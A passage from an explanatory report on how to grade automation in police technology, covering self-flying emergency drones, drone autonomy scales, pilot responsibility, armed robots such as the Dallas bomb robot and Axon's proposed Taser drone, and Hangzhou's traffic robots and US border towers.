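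| Carrying out the response | Officers go to the scene | Software mails the ticket |

A vendor could accurately advertise either Car A or Car B as a Level 4 patrol car, even though Car A automates little besides the driving and Car B could fine thousands of people without an officer reviewing any of the cases.

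## What level is a police drone?

A police drone on an emergency call often flies itself to the scene, but a person usually decides to send it, supervises the trip and does most of the work once it arrives. The flight therefore has no single level. Two scales made for drones give it different levels, and aviation rules make a person responsible for it whatever its level.

In a "drone as first responder" program, police keep drones at fixed sites, often on rooftops, and launch them when someone calls for help. About 1,700 American police agencies use drones, but only several dozen have such a program, according to *Drone as First Responder*, a guide from CJTTEC, a center that evaluates police technology. Skydio's operator manual for its X10 drone and the dock that houses it (2026) describes a current system in detail.

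### From the call to the launch

Suppose someone calls 911 about a man trying car doors behind a supermarket. In Brookhaven, Georgia, a communications operator would listen to the call live and decide whether a drone could help, for example by showing the scene before officers arrive. If so, the operator would ask a pilot on a rooftop to launch one. CJTTEC reports that Brookhaven's program handled more than 1,700 calls in 2024, with an average response time of 70 seconds, and that a drone arrived first on 72% of them.

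Software can shorten these steps. Skydio's *How to use DFR Command* describes how the operator picks an incident on a map, compares the available drones by distance and battery charge, chooses one and presses "Launch". Skydio's product page *DFR Command* also advertises call transcripts and summaries that reach the operator before dispatchers have formally logged the incident. The operator still makes the decision, but may base it on a summary that leaves out the caller's remark that the man seems to have a key.

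Some systems can launch without waiting for an operator. Skydio's *5 Tips for Implementing DFR Today, Not Someday* recommends launching drones automatically in response to 911 calls, gunshot sensors or license-plate readers, after which software assigns a remote pilot. Miami Beach is testing a narrower version, in which an officer's request for backup at a traffic stop can trigger a drone to launch and fly to the location of the officer's body camera without manual steering. CJTTEC notes that pilots still fly most of the city's missions by hand.

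A police drone can launch automatically after an officer's request or a gunshot sensor's alert, but only in the first case has a person decided that a drone is needed. If a firework sets off the sensor, the drone could be filming someone's backyard before anyone checks the alert.

### The flight out

After launch, the X10 flies to the incident by itself. Its routing software, Pathfinder, uses data on terrain and buildings, zones that the police have closed to their own drones, and height limits from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Because the software runs on the drone, the drone can finish the trip or return even if it loses its connection. Other departments have similar systems. In the FAA's *Drone Debrief*, David Cameron, who manages the police drone program in Campbell, California, describes a drone that leaves its box and takes "a pre-programmed route to our call".

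The pilot still has to check several things that Pathfinder doesn't, including temporary flight restrictions, such as those around a presidential visit. Skydio updates the terrain and building data only every 6 to 12 months, so the police must mark new towers and construction sites themselves.

A separate system uses six cameras to avoid obstacles. The standard setting keeps the drone about 26 inches from obstacles, and the pilot can reduce this to 11 or 4 inches or turn avoidance off. The system works only for stationary objects, so the pilot has to keep the drone away from cars, animals and other aircraft. It may also miss wires and thin branches. Skydio tells pilots to turn avoidance off in rain, which can obscure the cameras, so the pilot can have more to do when the view is worse.

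### Over the scene

People do more of the work once the drone arrives. *Drone First Responder Programs* (2023), by the American research nonprofit MITRE, describes a "teleoperator" who flew the drone, controlled its camera and told officers on the ground what it showed. The teleoperator was an experienced first responder, often at police headquarters. A separate pilot in command and visual observers watched the sky for crewed aircraft.

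Newer software does some of the camera work. The operator can set the X10 to stop a certain distance from the incident and to point its camera at the marked location as it approaches. Another feature steadies the picture while the drone hovers. But these features don't find the suspect, so if he has moved to the next row of cars, the operator has to notice and turn the camera.

The X10 can also follow a person with a feature called Shadow. Shadow is still in beta, a label Skydio uses for features that may be experimental or have known limitations. To follow someone, the drone must keep recognizing the same person as well as fly. If that person walks behind a truck and someone else comes out, the drone could fly perfectly but follow the wrong person. The operator steers less but must keep checking whom the drone is following.

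People also decide how to respond to what they see, and sometimes they send nobody. CJTTEC cites an estimate by Chula Vista police that live video showed a patrol response was unnecessary on 1,000 drone flights. If the man behind the supermarket turns out to be locked out of his own car, the operator might close the call without an officer speaking to him.

### The way back

The X10 can fly back and land in its dock by itself when the pilot recalls it or when its battery falls to a set reserve. The pilot can delay a low-battery return or cancel an automated landing, so in these cases the pilot is on the loop.

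In some emergencies, the drone acts without pilot control. If it enters what Skydio calls Attitude Mode, it descends and lands, and nobody can cancel the landing. An optional parachute also opens by itself when its sensors detect a failure. These are the least supervised actions of the flight, although few people would mean them when they call a police drone autonomous.

### A scale modeled on driving

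In 2019 the market research firm Drone Industry Insights published a scale numbered 0 to 5, like the SAE driving levels. The table paraphrases the version in RoboticLab's *Autonomy levels*.

| Level | What the drone does | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing by itself | Controls everything |
| 1 | Handles at least one function, such as keeping itself stable | Flies the drone |
| 2 | Can modify the operator's commands, for instance to hold its height or position | Remains responsible for safety |
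| 3 | Flies by itself under given conditions, such as on a preloaded route, and can adjust to avoid obstacles | Acts as the fallback |
| 4 | Flies by itself and uses duplicate systems to stay safe and working | Is out of control of the flight |
| 5 | Decides how to carry out its task, and plans and changes its own flight | Has no part in controlling the flight |

The X10's trip to the supermarket best fits Level 3, because the drone flies itself under limited conditions with a pilot as the fallback. Pathfinder also plans the route from data, which is part of the description of Level 5. But the drone falls short of Level 4, because its pilot remains in control and some failures force it to land. The X10 can meet part of Level 5 without reaching Level 4 because planning a route and surviving a failure without help are separate abilities.

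The drone drops to Level 1 or 2 once the pilot takes over above the parking lot. Each level is accurate for only part of the flight, so a salesperson could quote the higher one while a cautious police chief quotes the lower one.

### The JARUS levels

The Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), an international group of aviation regulators, assigns a level of automation to each function of a drone separately (JARUS, 2023). EU Drone Port's *JARUS Methodology for Evaluation of Automation* summarizes the levels, using control of flight speed as an example.

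| Level | Name | Who controls the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual operation | The pilot works the throttle without a speed reading |
| 1 | Assisted operation | The pilot works the throttle; the system shows the speed and its limits |
| 2 | Task reduction | The pilot chooses a speed; the machine works the throttle |
| 3 | Supervised automation | The machine chooses the speed; the pilot supervises |
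| 4 | Manage by exception | The machine chooses the speed and alerts the pilot if it passes a preset limit |
| 5 | Full automation | The machine controls the speed; nobody expects the pilot to monitor it or step in |

At Level 3, the pilot must monitor the function continuously. At Level 4, the pilot doesn't have to watch but must be available to step in. At Level 5, the pilot normally cannot intervene in real time. As with cars, a level applies only within a stated operational design domain.

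JARUS would reserve "autonomy" for systems that operate entirely without human intervention, which excludes many current drones. It also acknowledges that a "follow-me" mode is hard to grade, because sensing the person, controlling the flight and responding to obstacles may each be at a different level. This applies the reasoning behind a function profile in more detail to one feature.

JARUS defines the loop terms differently from writers on weapons. To JARUS, a human in the loop directly controls the system, whereas in writing on weapons that person approves its actions. If an operator approves a drone's launch and the drone then flies itself, the operator is in the loop for the launch by the weapons definition, but only on the loop for the flight.

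### Two grades for one flight

The table grades the X10's flight on both scales. The grades are estimates based on how Skydio describes each step.

| Step | Drone Industry Insights | JARUS |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding to launch, when an operator confirms | Not covered | 1; software supplies information |
| Planning and flying the route | 3, with some of 5 | 3 |
| Avoiding a building | 3 | 3 |
| Avoiding a crewed aircraft | 2 or below | 1; software shows nearby aircraft and the pilot avoids them |
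| Aiming the camera by hand | Not covered | 2; the pilot aims and the drone steadies the picture |
| Following a person | 2 or 3 | 3, if the pilot watches throughout |
| Returning to the dock | 3 | 3 |
| Making an emergency landing that nobody can cancel | No clear fit | 5 |

The industry scale covers flight control, so it does not grade the launch decision or the camera. It lists "smart" flight modes at Level 2. These could include following a person, though the drone then does more of the flying than the rest of Level 2 suggests. During the emergency landing the operator has no control, as at Level 4, but a drone that has to land has not stayed in working order.

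"Level 3" means different things on the two scales, although they appear to agree about the route. On the industry scale, the operator is a fallback, a term from the driving levels, where a Level 3 user doesn't have to watch the road. JARUS requires the pilot to watch continuously at Level 3 and only to be available at Level 4. A police chief who knows the driving levels might hear "Level 3" and let the pilot answer phones during the flight.

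The X10's supervised flights are at Level 3, even though the drone is housed in a dock, because Skydio expects its remote pilots to monitor the video and oversee the mission. EU Drone Port gives a "drone-in-a-box" surveillance system as an example of Level 4, but a dock automates charging, launching and landing and doesn't determine who has to monitor the flight.

Neither scale measures how hard the flight is. An older framework called ALFUS, which RoboticLab also describes, combines independence from people with the complexity of the mission and surroundings. It would distinguish a drone crossing an empty park from one flying between buildings in Miami Beach, even if the same software flew both.

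### Who is responsible for the flight?

A police drone's pilot remains responsible for it even when software does nearly all the flying. Skydio's manual makes the remote pilot in command "solely responsible" for safe operation in every phase of flight. An operator who presses "Launch" is therefore responsible for a route that software chose.

FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) divides responsibility between the manufacturer, which must design a system that does its job, and the pilot, who must conduct the flight safely. The FAA, like JARUS, treats automation as a property of tasks instead of whole aircraft, and it advises against broad terms such as "autonomous aircraft". It proposes four categories:

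- Assistive automation helps a pilot who is performing the task.
- Supervised automation performs the task while the pilot monitors it and can take over.
- Alternative automation needs no supervision while it operates, but the pilot can still perform the task.
- Autonomous automation needs no supervision and gives the pilot no means of performing the task.

Pathfinder best fits the supervised category, but the emergency landing that nobody can cancel is closer to autonomous automation. It would be unfair to blame a pilot for where the drone lands in that case, though the pilot could still be at fault for launching in bad conditions. The FAA's category is useful here because it requires the design to work in all possible conditions when no pilot can step in.

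Most American police programs fly under Part 107, the FAA's rules for drones under 55 pounds, with a waiver to fly beyond the pilot's sight. The FAA streamlined these waivers in April 2025 and now approves most within a week, according to CJTTEC. The pilot's certificate requires a written exam but no flight training, so police forces have to add their own. Miami Beach requires at least 80 hours.

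These rules ensure that somebody is answerable, but not that this person can control the drone well. Responsibility may also become harder to assign as airspace becomes more automated. In its *Whitepaper on the Automation of the Airspace Environment* (2024), JARUS expects automation to change whether the pilot, the air traffic controller or the operator is accountable for keeping aircraft apart. The paper leaves liability to each country's law.

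### What Part 108 would change

The FAA's proposed Part 108 would let qualified operators routinely fly drones beyond the pilot's sight without seeking a waiver for each case. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* describes it as a separate path that would complement Part 107.

As of December 3, 2026, the rule was not yet final, and the White House's regulatory office had been reviewing it since July 10 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). By law, the FAA must issue it by December 7. The agency published the proposal in August 2025, about 11 months late.

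The FAA's proposal would give final authority over a fleet to an operations supervisor, who would qualify through training or experience rather than a particular FAA certificate. A flight coordinator would provide tactical oversight. Drone U, a training company, describes both roles in its guide *New FAA Regulations*, though the FAA could still change them in the final rule. The arrangement would suit a police force with many drones because the supervisor would be responsible for the whole fleet, but it could also leave that person less directly involved in any one flight.

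The proposal would also change who has to give way. An X10 pilot must currently yield to all crewed aircraft. Under Part 108, some crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would have to yield to drones. Ryan lists exceptions for aircraft taking off or landing at airports and heliports, for busy controlled airspace and for the most densely populated areas, so nothing might change for many flights over cities. Where the new rule applied, the pilot's duty would change even though the drone's software, and therefore its level, stayed the same.

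### One person, several drones

Skydio's *The Future of Scalable, Autonomous Flight is Here with Dock for X10*, a 2024 launch announcement, presents the dock as a way for one person to command several drones. Police staffing can be very different, as in Miami Beach, which assigns at least two people to its single launch site during the week and on special-event weekends. One flies the drone and interprets the scene, and the other handles the radio.

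Researchers in human-robot interaction have a standard estimate of how many robots one person can handle, which they call "fan-out":

Drones per operator = (time a drone can be left alone ÷ time each intervention takes) + 1

A drone's neglect tolerance is how long it can be left alone. If this is 9 minutes and each intervention takes 3 minutes, the operator can help three other drones while the first flies alone, and so can manage four in total.

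The operator helps drone A for the first 3 minutes, then B, C and D for 3 minutes each, finishing at 12 minutes. By then A has been alone for 9 minutes and needs help again. With a fifth drone, the operator would not return to A until 15 minutes, so every drone would spend 3 minutes of each 15-minute cycle waiting.

The estimate assumes all the drones are alike, both times are constant and requests for help never overlap. It also assumes the operator can switch between drones instantly, never takes a break and has no other work. Police calls break most of these assumptions. If all four drones need help at once, the last one waits 9 minutes. If the operator needs an extra minute to get oriented after each switch, an intervention takes 4 minutes and the formula gives 3.25, or three drones in practice.

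At a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Human-Systems Integration Issues for UASs and Automation Technologies*, one speaker said drone operators struggle to work out where they are because their cameras give a narrow view and often don't point in the direction of flight. She cited US Air Force data showing that drones had six times the mishap rate of crewed aircraft, with human factors a significant cause. Military drones differ too much from an X10 for that figure to predict police accidents, but a police operator who switches between four video feeds has to get oriented again each time.

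Adding drones weakens oversight even when the formula allows it. The table assumes that the operator gives each drone a 3-minute turn.

| Drones | Share of the operator's time per drone | Time between turns | Design level of the routing software (JARUS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | None | 3 |
| 2 | 50% | 3 minutes | 3 |
| 3 | 33% | 6 minutes | 3 |
| 4 | 25% | 9 minutes | 3 |

The last column stays the same because the software is the same. But JARUS Level 3 requires continuous monitoring, which stops when the operator takes on a second drone and looks away from the first. Level 4 would allow the operator to look away, as long as the drone raised an alert whenever it needed help. The X10 cannot reliably detect thin wires, so it might never alert the operator to one.

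The answer also depends heavily on what the drone is doing. A drone hovering over an empty park might be safe unattended for 9 minutes, but one following a man through moving traffic might not be safe unattended at all if it can't avoid the traffic by itself. Its neglect tolerance would then be zero, and the formula would give one drone per operator, however long the intervention takes.

Software can reduce some of the risks of flying several drones at once. Skydio has a beta feature that automatically pauses a flight to keep two of its drones from colliding. The pilot can override the pause, though Skydio strongly advises against doing so over people. But a paused drone needs the pilot's attention, perhaps while another drone is over an armed suspect.

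A police force that wants to limit how many drones each operator handles could time real interventions and use the figures from its busiest hours, since an average would include many quiet nights. It could also log how many drones each operator is handling at any time, so that an investigator could tell whether the pilot of a crashed drone was also handling others.

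## What level is a robot that moves itself while a person controls the force?

No single level describes a robot that moves itself while a person controls the force. Its movement could rank near the top of Sheridan's scale while the decision to fire stays at the bottom, and an in-between level would describe neither accurately. Armed robots of this kind are rarer than one might expect from the debate about them. In the best-known cases of police using force through a robot, a person also steered the robot.

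### Dallas, where people controlled everything

On July 7, 2016, gunman Micah Johnson killed five police officers in Dallas, Texas, and wounded nine others. About two hours later, negotiations had ended and Johnson was barricaded in a parking garage. Officers attached a pound of C4 explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it into the garage by remote control, and detonated the charge, killing him (Sinclair, 2018, *Proposed Rules to Determine the Legal Use of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Platforms*).

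Movement and force were both at level 1 on Sheridan's scale, where the computer gives no help. An operator steered the robot, and officers decided to kill Johnson and detonated the charge. Driving the robot also aimed the explosive, which only had to be close enough to him.

San Francisco argued about the same kind of robot in 2022. The city's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 to let police use robots armed with explosives when lives were at stake and no alternative was available, Har and Lauer reported. The supervisors approved only remote-controlled robots, but the report's headline called them "killer robots", a phrase that campaigners use for weapons that select their own targets. Supporters could correctly say that nobody had proposed an autonomous weapon, but some people objected to police killing with any robot. Grading the robots wouldn't have settled that dispute, since both sides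 could have agreed on level 1. The city revoked its approval after a public backlash, according to Isaacs and colleagues.

### Drones in school hallways

Some American schools are installing drones that can use force on an attacker. Campus Guardian Angel, a startup in Austin, Texas, keeps small drones in boxes in school hallways. When a teacher presses an alert button, the company's pilots in Austin aim to fly drones to the gunman within 15 seconds. The drones can flash strobes, sound sirens, spray pepper gel and ram a person at 60 miles an hour. At least nine schools in Florida, Georgia and Colorado were due to have them, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters* (2026), which calls the company Mithril Defense. The first was Deltona High School in Florida, where the company planned to install 39, according to Blad's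 *Drones to Stop School Shootings* (2026). As of late July 2026, nobody had used the drones in a real shooting.

The published accounts describe manual flight, even for a drone that finds a gunman in 15 seconds. The Colorado Sun (2026) reported from a demonstration by pilots who also race drones professionally, one of whom wore goggles that show the drone's view. It said that staff in Texas would decide from second to second whether to switch on the lights, release the gel or ram the attacker. The Texas Tribune's *Photos* shows a team member mapping a route to a simulated threat. *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (Roebuck, 2026) reports that remote pilots deploy the sirens, strobes and pepper gel at Deltona, too. None of these accounts mentions automatic navigation or aiming. Software passes on the alerts and combines the school's camera feeds with a three-dimensional model of the building.

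The division of work is therefore close to that in Dallas, although the weapons are much weaker and the people using them work for a company. Its chief executive, Justin Marston, told Central Florida Public Media (2025) that the team first sounds the siren and orders the person to drop the gun and lie down, then uses pepper spray if the person doesn't surrender.

Ramming is harder to grade because the drone applies force by flying into someone. If the company later automated its drones' flight, it would have to decide whether the software could fly the last few feet before impact. If it could, ramming would have the same level of autonomy as the drone's movement, even if a person still controlled the pepper gel.

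### Axon's Taser drone

The closest to a mixed case is a Taser-armed drone that Axon, which makes the Taser electroshock weapon, proposed in June 2022 after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas. In its announcement, Axon (2022) described a remotely piloted drone with "targeting algorithms" to help the operator aim. A human operator who had accepted legal and moral responsibility would make every decision to use force. Fortune (2022) reported that the operator could ram the drone into the attacker if the Taser failed to stop them. Nine of the 12 members of Axon's ethics board resigned over the announcement, and Axon paused the project.

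| Function | Dallas robot, 2016 | School drones, 2026 | Axon's proposed drone, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | Operator steers | Pilot steers | Operator pilots; amount of automatic flight unspecified |
| Aiming | Operator parks the robot close enough | Pilot, as far as published accounts show | Operator, with help from software |
| Deciding to use force | Police | Company staff | Operator |
| Releasing the force | Police | Company staff | Operator |

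A self-flying version would not need much new technology. Skydio's X10 already flies itself to emergencies. *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police* (Roebuck, 2026) reports a $1.2 billion deal under which Axon is to be the only distributor of Skydio's drones to police in the United States and Canada. But Axon selling both companies' products isn't evidence of a combined product. Michael White, a criminologist at Arizona State University, told Har and Lauer that police don't buy everything companies offer them, citing body cameras with facial recognition. No police force appears to have publicly deployed a robot that navigates by itself and carries a weapon for a remote officer to fire.

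### Two drones with the same average

Suppose a police force is considering two Taser drones and grades three jobs on Sheridan's scale.

| Job | Drone A | Drone B |
|---|---|---|
| Moving | 7: flies itself, then reports what it did | 4: recommends a route, which the officer flies |
| Aiming | 4: recommends a point to aim at; the officer aims | 4: recommends a point to aim at; the officer aims |
| Releasing the weapon | 1: gives no help; the officer decides and fires | 4: recommends firing; the officer decides and fires |
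| Average | 4 | 4 |

The levels add up to 12 for each drone, so both average 4. But only drone B's software recommends using force, so an officer using drone A has to decide without a recommendation. If drone B's software recommends firing and the officer thinks the suspect is holding a phone, the officer has to overrule it, perhaps within a second or two, and may have to justify that choice later.

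The highest level is 7 for drone A and 4 for drone B. This figure is a useful warning that the machine does something without asking, but it doesn't show what. If a town banned armed drones with any function above level 5, it would reject drone A for flying itself and accept drone B, even though drone B suggests shooting people.

The lowest level is 1 for drone A and 4 for drone B. This happens to rank drone B correctly as more automated in its use of force, but it wouldn't work for every drone. Imagine a drone C that an officer steers by hand (level 1), that recommends where to aim (level 4), and that fires without asking and then reports the shot (level 7). Its average, median, highest and lowest levels are 4, 4, 7 and 1, the same as drone A's. A summary that ignores which level belongs to which job can't distinguish drone A, which never fires by itself, from drone C, which does.

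The loop terms describe drone C better, because the officer is out of the loop for its shots. They don't distinguish drone A from drone B, because an officer is in the loop for every shot either one fires.

A police force could instead give the release of the weapon more weight. If it counts eight times as much as each of the other jobs, drone A scores 1.9, drone B scores 4 and drone C scores 6.1. The order is sensible, but someone had to pick the number eight. The police could get the same order by ranking the drones by release level alone.

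### Does only the decision to fire matter?

Some people would go further and ignore the other levels. They would ask only whether a person decides to fire, because a shot cannot be undone and somebody must answer for it. Axon's first "law" for its drones required humans to "own decisions and remain accountable".

The company's ethics board wanted that protection too. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023), co-written by the nine board members who resigned, describes a year of work on an earlier version of the Taser drone. The board would have required a person to make each decision to use force. It ruled out standing instructions, such as an order to fire at every suspect holding a gun.

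Sinclair proposes that police robots should generally carry less lethal weapons the more autonomous they are. To apply this to drones A and B, a lawmaker would have to specify which function the autonomy refers to. Drone A should carry the weaker weapon if that function is movement, and drone B should carry it if the function is the decision to fire.

The opposing view is that automatic movement, camera framing and aiming shape the officer's decision, because they set the distance, the view and the time available. Suppose a man on a porch is holding something dark. Drone A flies itself to within 20 feet of him and points its camera at his hands. The kind of Taser the board considered has a maximum range of 25 feet, so the officer can now use it. If the software had stopped the drone at 40 feet, the officer would have had to talk, wait or move closer. The close view also leaves out a neighbor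 waving to show that the man lives there.

The drone's speed also affects the decision. If the officer can first make out the object from 60 feet away and the drone approaches at 20 feet per second, it covers the remaining 40 feet in two seconds. At 5 feet per second, the officer has eight seconds to look. The decision to fire is at level 1 either way.

Several of the board's other safeguards make sense only if these conditions matter. It wanted an officer at the scene, with a direct view of both the drone and the suspect unless this would be dangerous, and an independent audit of any AI that helped with aiming. It also wanted the weapon locked until a supervisor confirmed that firing would comply with policy, for instance by checking that the suspect was armed. Sheridan's scale describes one person and one computer, so it does not cover a second person whose approval the first one needs.

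### Distance, view and time in the real cases

Dallas shows that even a robot with little autonomy can keep the person who decides to use force away from the danger. Under American constitutional law, police use of force must be reasonable, and courts consider the perspective of officers on the ground, who may fear for their own safety. Friedman and colleagues point out that police may need different rules if a robot keeps officers out of danger. Their point applies to a remotely steered bomb robot as much as to drone A, though officers may still fear for other people.

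People can also limit what a pilot sees and how long the pilot has to decide, without software. Each Campus Guardian Angel team has 11 members, four of them pilots, according to Government Technology's *Texas Startup Proposes New Defense Against School Shooters*. One member tracks the threat, a commander directs the pilots toward it, and another chooses which camera angles to share. A pilot who rams someone may be relying on a colleague's judgment about who the gunman is. Curtis Lavarello, a school security consultant, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the drones might hit a fleeing student and that a pilot making a split-second decision might mistake a police officer for the shooter. Both errors are possible even when every function is at level 1.

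Automation matters more in Axon's design. If targeting software keeps the weapon pointed at one person, the officer who presses the trigger fires at whoever the software is following. If the software loses the suspect and locks onto a bystander, an officer who decides to shoot the suspect will shoot the bystander instead. A rule that covered only the decision to fire would not address this error, because the officer did make that decision.

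The release level is still the best single guide to who should be held responsible for a shot, but it is a poor way to judge whether that person was able to decide well. To judge that, a police force could ask whether changing each automatic function might change the officer's choice. Changing a drone's route across town rarely would, but changing how it flies the last 50 feet easily could. An armed drone therefore needs separate entries for the journey and the final approach.

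Neither view of the levels would have satisfied most of Axon's board. The board voted 8 to 4 against even a small trial in which a person decided on every shot and a supervisor confirmed it. The majority were worried mainly about the police rather than the drone. They thought that departments often fail to enforce their own policies, that the law shields officers from liability, and that some of the country's roughly 18,000 agencies would not be ready to use such a weapon responsibly.

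### Do people decide differently through a robot?

There is little direct evidence on whether police officers use force more readily through a robot. Friedman and colleagues cite scholars of military drones who warn that operators see people as figures on a screen and often share the decision to use force with a team. This could weaken an operator's sense of responsibility. The concern is plausible for police drones, but it doesn't come from experiments with police officers.

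The board also arranged a review of research on ordinary Tasers, which found only three studies able to say anything about cause and effect:

- In Chicago, total use of force rose by 10% after officers received Tasers, and firearm use did not fall. Use of force later declined after Axon changed its training materials.
- In the United Kingdom, officers used force 23% more often when colleagues with Tasers were on shift. The researchers did not assign the Tasers at random, so more aggressive officers may have been the first to sign up for them.
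- In a Las Vegas training exercise, officers used Tasers in place of both intermediate and more serious force.

None of these studies involved a robot. The review's caveat about the Las Vegas exercise was that the officers were in no danger and might behave differently on the street. An officer firing through a drone would also be in little danger, so the exercise may resemble remote force more closely than ordinary police work, though a single exercise is weak evidence.

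Campus Guardian Angel tested its drones against three special forces shooters playing attackers, and Marston said the result proved that the idea would work. Such a test can show whether drones overwhelm a known attacker, but not whether pilots choose the right person. Researchers could test that in a simulator by showing officers the same scenes through a hand-flown drone and a self-flying one, replacing the gun with a phone in half the scenes, and counting the wrongful shots.

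### When the signal drops

If a robot loses its radio link, it can perform only the functions that don't need a person. Drone A can still fly but cannot fire, because an officer has to press the trigger. Drone B can do neither, although it will need some automatic response, such as landing. Drone C can no longer steer but can still fire.

A weapon that fires at level 5 or below does not fire if it loses its link to the operator. At level 6, it fires when the countdown ends, even though nobody can veto the shot without a link, unless the designers have made the loss of signal cancel it.

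Drone A's movement also changes from level 7 to, in effect, level 10 when it loses its link, because it can no longer report to an officer until the connection returns. A camera drone such as Skydio's X10 can reasonably finish its trip. An armed drone that did so would bring a weapon within reach of a suspect while no officer could see or control it, so flying home would usually be safer.

Manual control also has risks when the link fails. If the Dallas robot had lost its signal halfway across the garage, police could have been left with a pound of explosive that they couldn't move. A ramming drone at 60 miles an hour covers 88 feet per second, so if its link fails 30 feet from the gunman, it hits about a third of a second later. That leaves no time for anyone to turn it away from a student who steps in front of it.

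A slow connection causes a milder version of the same problem. If the video and the pilot's commands together take a fifth of a second to travel between Texas and Florida, a drone at full speed moves almost 18 feet in that time, not counting the pilot's reaction time.

The link can also fail in just one direction. If the video freezes but commands still get through, an officer could fire at a man who put his hands up two seconds ago. A designer could prevent this by locking the trigger whenever the picture is more than, say, half a second old. With or without that lock, the decision to fire would be at level 1.

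## What level is a robot that detects by itself while a person confirms?

On May 1, 2026, fifteen humanoid robots went on traffic duty around the West Lake scenic area in Hangzhou, China. They detect violations and scold offenders by themselves, but people decide whether to punish anyone. On any scale, a robot like this would rank high for detecting and low for enforcing, so a single level describes it badly.

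The robot is 1.88 meters tall, weighs 98 kilograms and moves on wheels, according to AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026), a Reuters story. Its cameras, radar and onboard computer detect e-bike riders without helmets or with passengers, vehicles over the stop line, and pedestrians who cross against the signal. The robot then speaks to the offender. People's Daily Online's *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026) describes a robot asking "the gentleman in black" to reverse behind the line, which he did. If someone ignores three reminders, the system files a record and sends it to a traffic police warning center.

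Popa (2026) writes in *China’s robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you* that a human at the center decides what happens next. The Chinese state media accounts don't include what that person sees, how long a review takes or how often reviewers reject a record.

The robots drive between preset positions without remote control, and officers can monitor and dispatch them from a central platform. They therefore move much like a Knightscope K5 on a programmed route. Robots near the lake and the zoo mostly guide pedestrians and give directions, while those at major intersections focus on violations, according to *Robot traffic police deployed in Hangzhou* (2026) on the city's own website.

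The maker, SUPCON Information, says the Hangzhou robots have issued more than 170,000 warnings and helped cut monthly cases of helmetless riding and stop-line crossing by over 40%. Reuters could not verify these figures, and the city's traffic police did not respond to its questions. In late June, People's Daily Online put the number of warnings at just over 25,000. Both counts can be right only if the same 15 robots issued warnings almost six times as fast over the next eight weeks, or if the counts include different things.

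SUPCON also says that nearly 50 of its robots work in about eight cities and that it expects close to 200 by the end of the year. A walking robot from DEEP Robotics, a local competitor, gave violation warnings and patrolled preset routes at the Hangzhou Marathon on November 1, as Zhang (2026) reported in *Humanoid robot traffic police on duty at 2026 Hangzhou Marathon*.

### Towers on the American border

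The United States divides the work similarly along its borders, but on a much larger scale. Santana (2026) reports in *Trump's $46 billion 'smart wall' with Mexico bets on AI and scale* that surveillance towers scan an area, analyze what they detect and alert Border Patrol agents to anything suspicious. The agents then decide whether to go and look.

One model is a relocatable 33-foot tower with radar, day and night cameras and onboard AI. The program description in HigherGov's *CBP - Autonomous Surveillance Towers* says that agents "do not need to watch screens" because the system sounds an alarm when it identifies something. The Department of Homeland Security plans to increase its border towers of all kinds from 830 to 2,300 by 2034, according to a government audit that the Electronic Frontier Foundation summarized in July 2026. Some of the new towers will be autonomous, and the department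 will also upgrade older ones.

United States Congress' *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 90004* (2025) bars Customs and Border Protection (CBP) from spending the act's money on border towers unless it has tested them and accepted them as autonomous. Under the act's definition, an autonomous system must "accurately detect, identify, classify, and track items of interest in real time" and adjust its own operation without continuous human control. In April 2026, the contractor GDIT announced that its towers had passed, according to Intelligence Community News' *GDIT’s autonomous surveillance towers attain CBP certification*.

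This definition covers only detection, so a tower can be fully autonomous under the law while agents make every decision about the people it finds. A tower that needs someone to steer its camera doesn't qualify, even if it finds more people. The definition also requires accuracy but sets no minimum, so the required level depends on CBP's tests.

### Where the loop terms fall short

Whether a tower has an agent in the loop depends on which action the term refers to, and that isn't obvious. The agent is in the loop for an arrest, because no arrest happens until the agent drives out, but out of the loop for an alert, because the software raises it without the agent's approval. A CBP official and a critic could therefore each correctly use the term that suits them.

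The Hangzhou case has the same ambiguity. An officer is in the loop for a penalty, but the robot issues spoken reminders without an officer's approval or time for a veto. If it wrongly scolds a rider at a crowded intersection, it has carried out a minor police action that no person decided on.

The four-stage model from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens does better because it grades each stage separately.

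| Stage | Reminder in Hangzhou | Penalty in Hangzhou | Border tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Robot | Robot | Tower |
| Analyzing information | Robot | Robot; an officer may check the record | Tower; an agent may check the picture |
| Selecting a decision | Robot | Officer | Agent |
| Acting | Robot | Officer | Agent |

The second and third columns have the same robot, camera and software but differ in the last two rows. The penalty and the border tower have nearly identical profiles, although one concerns a bicycle helmet and the other a person crossing a desert at night.

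The model can also distinguish two towers that the loop terms do not separate. Suppose one tower streams continuous video to an agent and draws a box around anything suspicious, while another sends nothing until it has an alert. An agent decides on every response in both cases, but the agent watching the stream shares the analysis and might notice a figure the software missed. The other agent can judge only what the software selected.

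Neither a level nor the four-stage profile shows whether an officer studies each record for a minute or clicks through 200 in a morning.

### How many alerts are right?

An alert is a machine's report that it has found something of interest, and confirmation is a person's decision that the alert is correct. The value of confirmation depends partly on how many alerts are wrong, which is often more than people would expect from the software's accuracy.

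Suppose police put a face-recognition camera at the entrance to a train station. Ten thousand people pass in a day, and five of them are on a watchlist of wanted people. The software detects 90% of the wanted people and raises a false alert for 0.1% of everyone else.

- True alerts: 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 a day, on average
- False alerts: 9,995 × 0.001 = about 10 a day
- Share of alerts that are right: 4.5 ÷ 14.5 = 31%

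The software correctly ignores 999 of every 1,000 passers-by who are not wanted, but more than two-thirds of its alerts are wrong because wanted people are so rare. It raises about ten false alerts among almost 10,000 people who are not wanted, and at most five correct ones for the five who are.

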